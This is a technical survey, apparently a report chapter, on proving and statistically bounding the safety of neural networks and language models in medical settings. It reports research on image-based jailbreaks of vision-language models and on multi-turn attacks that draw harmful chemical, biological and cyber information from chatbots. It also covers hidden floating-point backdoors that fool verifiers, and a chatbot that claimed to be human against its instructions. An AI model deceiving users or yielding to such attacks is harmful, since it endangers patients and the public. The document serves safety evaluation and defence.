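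The 2026 competition used 1,080 of these properties, chosen at random, with a limit of 20 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all of them, proving 418 and refuting 662.

The verifiers could not have done better, but the classifiers failed 61 per cent of the properties, and 418 is the number that matters to a buyer.

The counterexamples were easy to find. SuperSimple, which stops before branch and bound, found all 662 but proved only 161 of the 418 true properties. Some tools made mistakes even on networks this small. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 86 answers on this benchmark and nnenum for 54, so an assessor would be wise to run a second verifier.

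A counterexample in safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A refuted property is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than in the dosing model, where a counterexample describes a possible patient.

### Where boxes and sentences differ

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three versions of a question landed at (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3). The smallest box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in both directions. It includes the corner (0.1, 0.3), which is far from all three sentences. If the classifier doesn't flag that corner, the property is false, even though the classifier flags all three versions of the question.

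This problem is much worse with 30 numbers. The box has about a billion (2³⁰) corners but contains only 17 sentences. If all its sides were equally long, each corner would be 5.5 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is. Most of the box is far from any known sentence, but the verifier has to rule out violations everywhere in it.

Conversely, a user may ask the same question in words whose embedding falls outside the box, and the proof then doesn't apply.

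A box can also contain a sentence that doesn't belong there. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about identity. If its embedding is in a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly flag it. This is only a nuisance in a disclosure filter, but if a developer had verified a box of supposedly safe messages, a dangerous message inside it would be certain to get through.

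Generating variants by rule can cause the same error. Casadio and colleagues did not add negations to the medical queries, because "no pain when straightening knee" is no longer clearly a request for medical help.

### How much language the boxes cover

Casadio and colleagues measured the mismatch by generating new variants of the training sentences and counting how many fell inside a box. They compared boxes built from variants against cubes, which let each of the 30 numbers vary by the same fixed amount from its value for one sentence. The variants were word-level changes for R-U-A-Robot and whole-sentence paraphrases for the medical set.

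| Dataset and shape | New variants inside | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, cubes of ±0.005 | 2.0% | 88.7% | 98.2% |
| R-U-A-Robot, cubes of ±0.05 | 38.5% | 1.8% | 18.5% |
| R-U-A-Robot, boxes around variants | 47.7% | 11.7% | 45.1% |
| Medical, cubes of ±0.005 | 0.1% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| Medical, cubes of ±0.05 | 28.5% | 38.0% | 62.6% |
| Medical, boxes around variants | 28.7% | 61.6% | 82.2% |

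(The results for the smallest cubes come from ERAN, an incomplete verifier, and the others from Marabou.)

The smallest cubes had the highest share of proofs but were the least useful. For the medical set, they contained 10 of 11,209 new variants. Casadio and colleagues warn that a developer who looked only at the share of proofs would choose these cubes and get "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless results".

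Larger shapes contain more sentences but are harder to verify. The largest was a single box around all the identity questions, trimmed to exclude the other training sentences. It contained 51 per cent of the new variants, but the verifier could not verify it for any of the networks tested.

How easily a region can be verified depends on its shape as well as its size. For R-U-A-Robot, the boxes around variants had about the same average volume as the ±0.05 cubes, but they contained more new variants, and the verifier proved over six times as many boxes as cubes. The medical boxes were about 200 times larger than the cubes and still easier to prove.

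A shape can also be too tight. Casadio and colleagues describe the convex hull, which contains only the sentences and blends of them, as ideal but too computationally demanding. However, 17 points span at most 16 of the 30 dimensions, so their hull would have no volume and would almost certainly exclude a new paraphrase. Some of the empty space in a box lets it cover sentences that nobody has written yet.

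The coverage figures are optimistic for several reasons. They count variants inside any box, including boxes that the verifier failed to prove. If the variants were spread evenly over the boxes, only about 22 per cent for R-U-A-Robot and 24 per cent for the medical set would fall in a proved box, even after robust training. The new variants also came from the same training sentences, by the same kinds of change, and real users' wording will differ more from those sentences. For R-U-A-Robot, the changes included typing errors and altered words but no whole-sentence paraphrases.

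### What training changed

Robust training in these experiments means searching each box for the point the classifier handles worst and training on it. Adding the variants to the training data did not work. On the medical set, it lowered the share of proved boxes from 61.6 to 38.2 per cent, while training on the worst points raised it to 82.2 per cent.

The results also depended on the verifier. α,β-CROWN proved 88.4 per cent of the same medical boxes, so some of the boxes that Marabou left unproved do have the property. CORA proved 29 per cent using boxes and 56 per cent using zonotopes, which fit the sentences more closely.

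Robust training lowered these classifiers' accuracy by about one percentage point, far less than certified training lowers the accuracy of image networks. But the kind of mistake also changed, which overall accuracy doesn't show. In a second set of experiments, using Vicuna's paraphrases, Casadio and colleagues reported the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly (precision) and the share of relevant questions that the classifier caught (recall).

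| Classifier | Flags that were correct | Questions caught | Altered questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, ordinary | 95.7% | 91.3% | 71.9% |
| R-U-A-Robot, robust | 85.0% | 98.6% | 94.7% |
| Medical, ordinary | 95.2% | 93.3% | 89.6% |
| Medical, robust | 93.4% | 97.4% | 95.2% |

The robust disclosure filter misses far fewer identity questions, especially when someone has altered the wording, but it raises more false alarms. Assuming half the test sentences were identity questions, as in the full dataset, the share of other sentences flagged rose from about 4 to 17 per cent. Identity questions are rare in most real conversations, so most of the filter's flags there could be false alarms.

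The safeNLP properties only require the classifier to flag everything in a box, so a classifier that flagged every message would pass all 1,080. In one experiment with a much larger embedding model of 2.7 billion parameters, the robust disclosure filter caught 99.8 per cent of identity questions, but only 60 per cent of its flags were correct. An assessor should ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary messages alongside the proofs, just as a dosing controller must be required to treat the patient.

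### Earlier proofs about changed words

Researchers had been certifying language classifiers for several years before safeNLP. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues trained models to be provably robust to word substitutions. They gave each word a list of permitted replacements. If every word in a 100-word film review has four replacements, the review has 5¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10⁷⁰. Jia and colleagues drew a box around the embeddings of each word's replacements and used interval bounds to cover every combination at once.

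When an attack searched for the most damaging replacements, their model still classified 75 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 8 per cent for a model with ordinary training.

Unlike safeNLP, this kind of proof uses word embeddings from a fixed table, so it covers the whole path from the words to the answer, and every sentence on the permitted list is certain to be inside the set. Its main limit is that the list doesn't include rearranged sentences. Replacing a word can also change the right answer. Casadio and colleagues note that changing "good" to "best" can affect whether one sentence follows from another.

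Later work covered other changes. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues certified models against typing errors. Johannes Welbl and colleagues verified that a model does not become more confident as words disappear from its input. Yuhao Zhang and colleagues certified recurrent networks, which read text word by word, by reusing calculations for sentences that begin the same way.

The deterministic proofs that Casadio and colleagues list cover transformers with up to about a million parameters, while statistical methods have reached models with about a billion. Almost all this work used film reviews, news and similar texts. Of the 11 datasets in the earlier studies, Casadio and colleagues class only one, a collection of toxic comments, as safety-critical.

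### Smart Turn

A voice assistant also has to detect when the user has finished speaking. The 2026 competition had a benchmark for this, named after the model described in *Smart Turn Multimodal*. The model has about 20 million parameters and combines up to eight seconds of sound with about one second of video. Mouth movements and gaze help it distinguish a pause for thought from the end of a turn.

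It extends the audio-only model with 8 million parameters described in *Smart Turn v3.x*. The audio version is the default way to detect the end of a user's turn in Pipecat, an open-source toolkit for voice assistants, according to Pipecat's *Smart Turn Overview*. *Smart Turn v2*, the page for an earlier version, lists voice agents, live transcription and call centres among the intended uses.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck refuted all 50 properties in the benchmark, and no other tool settled any. In a medical conversation, a mistake of this kind could make the assistant interrupt a patient before they mention the symptom that matters. However, Ladner and colleagues published the results before they had received a description of the benchmark. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary background noise could cause these failures or only an artificial disturbance. The results also don't apply to the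 audio-only version that Pipecat uses by default.

Because every property was false, the benchmark gives no evidence that either tool could prove a true property of this model.

### What stays unproved

In safeNLP, the proof covers only what happens after Sentence-BERT has turned the message into numbers. The version that Casadio and colleagues used has 22 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the verified classifier. Nobody has proved that it places all identity questions near one another. If a developer replaces it with a newer embedding model, the old boxes no longer correspond to the same sentences, so the developer has to rebuild them, retrain the classifier and run the verifier again.

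The proof also doesn't cover the language model that writes the reply. Casadio and colleagues tested using instructions instead of a filter. They told Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot from 2023, to give a fixed disclosure whenever a user asked about its nature. It did so for 58 per cent of identity questions, and it claimed to be human at least five times. When told to decline medical queries, it sometimes gave the required disclaimer and then the medical advice. Current models follow instructions much better, but an instruction still doesn't guarantee the reply.

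Finally, the classifier processes one message at a time. "Would two be all right?" is a medical question if the previous message was about painkillers, but the words alone don't show this. A user can also spread a question over several messages or hide it in a long story. Extending the boxes to whole conversations would mean embedding far longer texts with far more variants, so researchers who study conversations mostly use sampling.

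### What a verified filter can promise

For each of the 418 proved boxes, a developer can promise that the filter will flag any message whose embedding falls inside. These messages include the original sentence and its variants, which are few enough to check by running the classifier on each one. The proof also covers messages nobody has thought of yet, as long as their embeddings fall inside the box.

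The guarantee is most useful if ordinary software handles flagged messages. The software can answer an identity question with a fixed statement that the user is talking to an AI, and it can refuse a medical question or pass the conversation to a nurse. The language model never receives the message, so its unpredictability can't affect the reply. For disclosure, such a filter is mainly useful where the law requires a truthful answer when a user asks whether they are talking to an AI.

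A developer could get the same guarantee without a verifier. The software could store all 1,080 boxes, compare each new embedding with them, and flag any message that falls inside one, whatever the classifier's answer. This takes at most 64,800 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer, and it makes every property true, including the 662 that the classifiers failed. It would also flag any harmless sentence in a box. For a classifier this small, finding boxes that contain what users will write is harder than proving the properties.

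Outside the boxes, the developer has only test results. The robust disclosure filter missed about one in 19 altered identity questions in the test, and no proof about the boxes sets an upper limit on how often it will miss a question from a real user.

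## Statistical guarantees for models too large to prove

A developer who can't prove anything about a model can still run it many times and calculate how often it is likely to fail. This statistical certificate is possible for a model of any size because it requires only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical certificate of local robustness. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed its usual form in 2019. A program makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise with a chosen standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs a classifier on each copy. The most common answer becomes the system's answer.

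The program then classifies a fresh batch of noisy copies and calculates a lower limit p on that answer's true share of the vote. If p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. If p is one half or less, the system abstains. Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse calculation. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

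The method works because a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies around it. If the image moves by a distance d, the answer's share of the vote cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), for any classifier. This bound equals one half when d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which gives the formula for R.

Suppose all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer. For 99.9 per cent confidence, p is the share at which a unanimous vote would have only a 0.1 per cent chance:

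p¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so p ≈ 0.99993 and R ≈ 3.8σ.

A unanimous vote gives the largest radius possible for its number of copies, which is 1.5σ for 100 copies, 2.5σ for 1,000 and 3.2σ for 10,000.

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, 3.8σ is a distance of 1.9. A change of that size is enough to turn one black pixel white, but spread evenly over an image of VGG-16's input size, it alters each value by only about 1.2 grey levels out of 255. A slightly different exposure could exceed that distance.

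The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, so a hospital that wants the guarantee has to run the whole vote on each patient's scan. A larger σ gives a larger radius but usually more wrong answers, because the classifier has to recognise noisier images.

### Large models and medical images

Developers often put a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this approach to certify 71 per cent of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, at a radius of 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows their set-up and uses BEiT-large, a classifier with about 300 million parameters.

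Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to LLaVA 1.6, a model with at least 7 billion parameters that answers questions about images. An attacker can alter a picture so that such a model obeys a harmful request it would normally refuse. Seferis and colleagues kept the request fixed, added noise to the picture, and had a second language model judge each reply harmful or harmless. If the majority verdict is "harmless", it would remain so after any change to the picture within the radius.

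Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid despite the judge's mistakes if its error rate is below one half. However, their proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. Suppose 60 per cent of the replies are harmful, and the judge passes 30 per cent of those but never flags a harmless one. Its overall error rate is only 18 per cent, but it labels 58 per cent of the replies harmless, so the system could receive a certificate although most of its replies are harmful.

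Computing time is the main practical obstacle. On four data-centre GPUs, a vote of 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and a vote of 1,000 took 38 seconds. The smaller vote still gave about 60 per cent of the larger one's radius, so a developer can save a lot of time by accepting a smaller guarantee.

*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that a method with even a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate is unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. But if all 100,000 copies agree, the chance of error can be cut from one in 1,000 to one in a billion without more samples, and the radius shrinks only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. The paper instead proposes a network designed so that its output cannot change quickly as its input changes, which gives a deterministic certificate without a vote. It reports building such networks with a billion parameters. A developer has to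 choose this design before training, so it doesn't help with an existing model.

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) used smoothing and a denoiser to certify outlines in chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopies. It predates the two later claims to be the first to verify medical segmentation, although those concerned deterministic proofs. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) adapted three medical vision-language models to noise by learning a short additional input instead of retraining them. On skin-cancer images in 16 classes, certified accuracy was 70 per cent at the smallest radius tested and 41 per cent at the largest. Without the adaptation, it was 26 per cent at the smallest radius and 6 per cent at the largest, the same score a model would get by giving every image the same answer.

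Certified results for larger medical models are still missing. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions about medical images. An attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained version from 95 to about 25 per cent, while a version trained on attacked images was still 84 per cent accurate under attack. They also propose smoothing to certify robustness, but they report no certified radius and call certification at a realistic scale an open problem. At the speed Seferis and colleagues measured, taking a vote over 1,000 noisy copies for each of the 17,662 test questions would take almost eight days.

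Text is harder still, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can by adding noise. *CluCERT* (2025) points out that smoothing suits language models whose weights are secret, but that its use on text remains limited.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits how often a model's answers will be wrong on new cases, whereas smoothing concerns changes to one input. Conformal prediction needs a trained model and a calibration set of cases with known answers that the developer kept out of training.

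For example, a developer might have 99 calibration photographs of skin lesions and a model that gives a probability to each possible diagnosis. The developer scores each photograph as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, then takes the 95th smallest score as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15 for each new patient. The list will include the true diagnosis at least 95 per cent of the time.

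If the new patient resembles the calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. This proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is. A poor model gets the same guarantee but produces long lists, so a buyer should ask how many diagnoses a typical list contains.

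The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging population satisfy this.

Henrik Olsson and colleagues tested conformal prediction on prostate biopsies in 2022. Their system was trained on 7,788 biopsies to detect cancer. On 794 new ones from the same laboratory and scanner, it made 14 errors. With conformal prediction it made one, because it flagged 22 per cent of the biopsies as too uncertain and left them to a pathologist. On unusual types of tissue, the method reduced the error rate from 25 to 2 per cent, but it flagged 80 per cent of cases.

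### Conformal risk control

Risk control extends the method to other kinds of error. A developer of image triage software might want to miss no more than 1 per cent of bleeds. The developer chooses the strictest threshold for flagging a scan that still satisfies

(bleeds missed in calibration + 1) / (number of bleeds in calibration + 1) ≤ 0.01.

With 999 calibration bleeds, the threshold may miss at most nine. The extra 1 treats the next patient as a possible miss.

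This guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions of the procedure, including the choice of calibration cases. If many hospitals each calibrated the software on their own 999 bleeds and allowed nine misses, the average miss rate would be 1 per cent, but about one hospital in 20 would have a true miss rate above 1.57 per cent. A regulator who wants confidence about one product needs a stricter calculation. *C-SafeGen* (2026) offers one for language models, with an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output that holds with a stated probability.

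Standard risk control also assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the error. This is true of missed bleeds, but not of the share of false claims in a medical answer. If an answer contains four claims, one of them false, and a stricter filter removes two true ones, the false share rises from 25 to 50 per cent. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by starting from the safest setting and stopping before the first one that fails. The paper reports that on medical questions this method controlled the false share more closely than existing methods and kept more true claims.

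Their main method addresses the common problem of releasing an improved model without first letting it harm people. The developer has an old model known to be safe and records of its replies. If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to give a certain reply, that reply counts three times in the estimate of the new model's risk. The developer then limits how much more likely the new model may be than the old one to give any reply, using the records to choose the loosest limit that keeps the expected risk below the target. In use, the system rejects some of the replies it draws to stay within the limit.

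This works only if users keep asking the same kinds of question. Prinster and colleagues explain that the developer knows exactly how the new model's behaviour differs from the old one's, but not how the world will respond.

### A new hospital or patient group

Nobody can calculate in advance how a new hospital's cases will differ from the calibration cases. The two sets are not exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies.

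A different mix of patients is enough to invalidate the certificate. Suppose the triage software misses 0.5 per cent of bleeds in adults and 5.5 per cent in children, and that children are a tenth of the calibration cases. The average miss rate is 1 per cent, so the certificate is correct for that mix, but at a children's hospital the software would miss 5.5 per cent.

The children at the first hospital face that risk too, because the certificate's guarantee holds for patients as a group, not for each one. *Science of Safe AI* similarly warns that, in clinical AI, each new patient might differ from the training data.

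A developer can calibrate separately for children, which gives them their own guarantee. At a target of 1 per cent, this takes at least 99 children with bleeds, and 99 is enough only if the software misses none of them. Developers can't do this for every combination of age, disease and scanner, because the groups soon become too small. A new hospital can recalibrate with its own cases, but it must first collect them and have experts label them. Detecting that a guarantee has failed takes much less data than restoring it. Olsson and colleagues found that conformal prediction could reveal a problem with another laboratory's biopsies from as few as ten samples.

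### Sampling a language model's behaviour

For language models, researchers usually define a distribution of prompts, draw some at random, run the model on them, and have a judge mark each reply as acceptable or not. They then use the number of failures to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true failure rate with at least 95 per cent confidence. The upper end is the failure rate that would give a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing that few failures or fewer, and the lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing that many or more.

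*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such distributions. The programmer builds a graph of facts, scenes or questions, and the program turns random parts of it into prompts. One example generates multiple-choice questions from PrimeKG, a medical database covering about 17,000 diseases. The correct answer is in the database, so a program can mark the reply without a language model as judge. This tests whether a model can read medical facts, but not whether its advice is safe.

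In a new example, a driving simulator produces pictures of a road, and two models, each with 7 billion parameters, answer questions about them. The table gives the 95 per cent intervals for the share of correct answers.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5 | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
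| Must the vehicle stop? | LLaVA-1.5 | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

Chaudhary and colleagues emphasise Qwen2-VL's failure in the rain and call it a critical safety risk. But the turn was always possible in these scenes, so the model's error was to be too cautious. LLaVA's answers about stopping are more worrying, because in one case it told a car to drive on towards a visible barrier. The interval doesn't separate that error from stopping on an empty road, although only one of them could kill someone. (The sample size also needs checking. The paper gives it as 200, but reports an accuracy of 83.2 per cent, which is impossible with 200 answers. 208 correct answers out of 250 would fit both the accuracy and the interval.)

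The result also depends heavily on what counts as the model's behaviour. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and its settings determine how it picks one. The verifier in *BEAVER* (2025) calculates firm limits on the total probability of unacceptable replies to one prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues combined it with 50 random prompts that tried to extract a private email address, and concluded that Qwen-3, with 4 billion parameters, had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing one. When they drew one reply per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval for the share of safe replies was 94 to 99 per cent. Both results can be correct, but the second is closer to what a user of the default settings would see.

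### Whole conversations

A model that refuses a harmful question may answer it later in the same conversation. If each turn is certified separately and the probabilities are multiplied, the guarantee weakens as the conversation gets longer. When each turn is safe with a probability of 99 per cent, the lower bound for 20 turns is only 82 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to reduce this weakening by grouping similar turns.

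Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, avoided the multiplication by sampling whole conversations. They took 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote 100 related but less obviously harmful questions. The researchers then drew sequences of questions in four ways:

- at random, sometimes with added text designed to defeat the model's safeguards;
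- as a path from one question to a similar one;
- as a path that had to end close to the harmful goal;
- adaptively, moving towards the goal when the model answered and away from it when the model refused.

They drew 50 conversations for each goal and method, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply gave away the harmful information. The table shows the median interval for whichever method had the highest lower limit.

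| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1–17% | 0.1–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–11% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10–34% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21–49% | 43–72% |
| Mistral Large | 55–82% | 65–89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55–82% | 72–94% |

(Amazon makes Nova, and three of the paper's authors work there.)

These models are now old, but the comparison with simpler tests is still informative. For DeepSeek-R1, in 157 of 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and method, the lower limit on the failure rate in conversations was more than five percentage points above the rate when Wang and colleagues asked the questions one at a time. Earlier unrelated questions made refusals less likely, and earlier answers helped the model infer what the user wanted.

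The intervals are wide because 50 conversations is a small sample. Even with no failures, the upper limit would be 7 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, as many as 14 of the 272 intervals for each model could also be expected to miss the true rate.

### Conditions that are easy to break

A sampling certificate applies only to the system that the developer sampled. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists what must stay fixed for its guarantee to hold: the model's weights, the way it picks words, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the distribution of users' prompts. A chatbot company often changes some of these, and it can't control what users type.

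Choosing the best version after testing also weakens the evidence, because the winner may have been lucky. A developer who tries 20 versions and reports only the best with an ordinary confidence interval overstates the evidence. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which chooses instructions for a model that blocks attacks, corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the candidates. With 20 candidates and 95 per cent confidence overall, each one needs 99.75 per cent. After n attacks without a miss, the upper limit on the rate of missed attacks is then about 6/n, instead of the 3/n that would apply to a single candidate.

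The interval also does not account for the judge's mistakes. If GPT-4o misses a fifth of the harmful replies and raises no false alarms, the true rate is a quarter higher than the measured rate.

### Attackers and very rare failures

A user who wants a harmful answer doesn't draw prompts at random. If a model fails in one conversation out of 1,000, someone who starts 1,000 separate conversations has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. An attacker can also use a method outside the tested distribution, and then the upper limit on the failure rate doesn't apply.

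The lower limit does not have this weakness. If at least 72 per cent of the conversations in a published distribution produce harmful answers, an attacker can draw from that distribution and expect to succeed quickly, and better attacks can only increase the danger. Sampling is therefore much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. But *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sample without a harmful reply gives a lower limit of zero, however dangerous the rare failures are.

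These samples are too small to establish very low failure rates. To support a limit of one harmful reply in 100,000, Wang and colleagues would have needed 6,000 times as many conversations for each goal and method, with no failures.

An automatic judge could make a test of that size practical. If it flagged 1 per cent of 300,000 medical conversations, clinicians would have to read only 3,000, which would take about 250 hours instead of 25,000. But the developer has to know how many harmful replies the judge misses. Measuring that requires a good collection of harmful replies, which nobody has for rare and unfamiliar kinds of harm.

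### A modest bound on the real model

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that sampling gives the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models, because verifiers don't scale to them and many companies keep their weights secret. This is largely right for today's chatbots. The safeNLP proofs cover only a small classifier, while a sample of conversations tests the whole chatbot, including the system prompt, and measures what users receive.

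The argument doesn't apply to closed-loop dosing, where a verifier can check the network itself and a statistical limit would be a poor substitute for a proof.

Even a modest limit on unsafe replies would be a considerable advance for a medical chatbot. Showing that fewer than one reply in 1,000 is unsafe takes about 3,000 conversations without an unsafe reply, few enough for clinicians to read every one. The best chatbot in the 2025 test of patients' questions gave unsafe answers at 50 times that rate. A regulator would learn more from such a limit than from a proof about a filter, provided the developer draws the conversations at random from real use and repeats the test after each change to the system.

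## From a proved network to a safe running system

A certificate covers a mathematical function, but a patient's dose comes from a program on a chip that reads a sensor and controls a pump. The dose can be wrong despite the certificate because the chip may round its numbers, the verifier may have a bug, or the developer may have retrained the network since the proof.

### Rounding and the order of additions

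Verifiers usually treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers store them in floating-point form, which keeps only 24 binary digits in the 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format.

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer working from left to right in 32-bit floating-point format gets 0. The intermediate result, 2²⁴ + 1, needs 25 binary digits, one more than the format holds, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴ before subtracting. The 64-bit format has room for the extra digit and gives 1.

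The order of the additions matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. The difference can be much larger than 1. If a 32-bit program adds up 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it again, the result is 512. If it starts with 2²⁴, adds the ones one at a time and then subtracts 2²⁴, the result is 0, because each added one is lost to rounding. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the GPU processes at once.

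In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a node that calculates a sum like those above. Depending on the result, other nodes either leave the classifier's answers alone or change them. The altered classifiers were 98.11 per cent accurate when the trigger was inactive and 0.11 per cent accurate when it was active. One version failed when a GPU processed one image at a time but worked normally when the same GPU processed ten at a time. A laboratory that tested such a model in batches would miss the errors that appear when a hospital runs it on single scans.

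Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks. Every configuration missed the trigger that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on order. The verifiers' methods are sound for the exact network, but not necessarily for the network in use.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce weights that cancel in this way, and the hardest trigger never activated in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. The main concern for a developer who trained the network is a small rounding error close to a limit, but a hospital that buys a network faces a security risk, because the supplier could hide a fault that verification would miss.

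### Allowing for rounding

Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic is sound for the deployed network if it follows the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed program. The program must therefore always add in the same known order. They suspect that finding the worst order when the actual one is unknown is NP-hard, and they offer no verifier that does it.

A developer can manage without the exact worst case. A standard bound from numerical analysis covers every order. When a 32-bit program adds up n products, the rounding error is at most about

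n × 2⁻²⁴ × (the total size of the products, ignoring their signs).

For 128 products with a total size of 1,000, the bound is 0.008. For the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ it is about 6, which is larger than the correct answer of 1, so the computed result is unreliable. The developer can widen the limits at each layer by the bound for that layer and require the property to hold for the wider limits. The bound assumes plain multiplication and addition at the stated precision. Some libraries use faster methods or fewer digits, and the developer has to switch these off or allow for them.

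Engineers can also try to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows why with SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. So even if engineers prove that a formula never lowers the dose as glucose rises, the program could still lower it by a tiny amount.

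The paper reports tests of eight software verifiers on 912 programs with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 per cent, and no answer for the rest, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For a whole network, widening the limits is more practical for now.

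### Quantised networks

Developers often shrink a network to fit a small chip by quantising it, which means rounding its weights and intermediate values to a limited set of levels. This rounding is much coarser than floating-point rounding.

The invented dosing model contains the weight 0.95, which becomes 0.9375 if the developer rounds it to the nearest sixteenth. The dose for a patient with a glucose of 10 and no active insulin then rises from 4 units to 4.75. Rounding to the nearest eighth makes the weight 1, and the same patient receives only 1 unit. A proof that the original model never gives more than 4.5 units would be correct, but the model rounded to sixteenths would exceed that limit.

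A developer can run a verifier on the quantised network directly. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) write in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* that exact methods for this require a lot of computation and scale poorly. They instead bound how far the outputs of the original and quantised networks can differ. Their method encloses each network's possible outputs in a zonotope and subtracts one zonotope from the other.

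A limit on how far the quantised model's output can differ from the original's lets the developer keep the original proof. If the original model never gives more than 4 units and the two never differ by more than 0.8, the quantised model never gives more than 4.8.

For the two smallest input regions tested on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the more precise of the two new methods gave error limits 70 to 85 per cent narrower, on average, than an existing method that also tracks how values vary together. The existing method did better on larger regions.

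Quantisation also helps with verification. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the available memory, so a network that uses only whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem with the order of additions.

### Mistakes in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. Five of the 13 tools had none. The count combines wrong answers with violations reported without a valid counterexample. An unsupported violation wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof could put a dangerous product into use.

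A tool can have a clean record and still be unsound, because the organisers can usually penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, tests a network at many points and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer says that these answers are unsound, yet it received credit for 204 proofs and was penalised only twice.

Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. Some properties in SoundnessBench have counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual attacks, so a tool that reports a proof for one of these is wrong. α,β-CROWN proved 14 of the benchmark's 60 properties and refuted 45. It received one penalty, on the remaining property, which no tool settled. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. Vibecheck settled 53 properties without a penalty, which is more surprising than α,β-CROWN's good result because the α,β-CROWN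 team proposed the benchmark.

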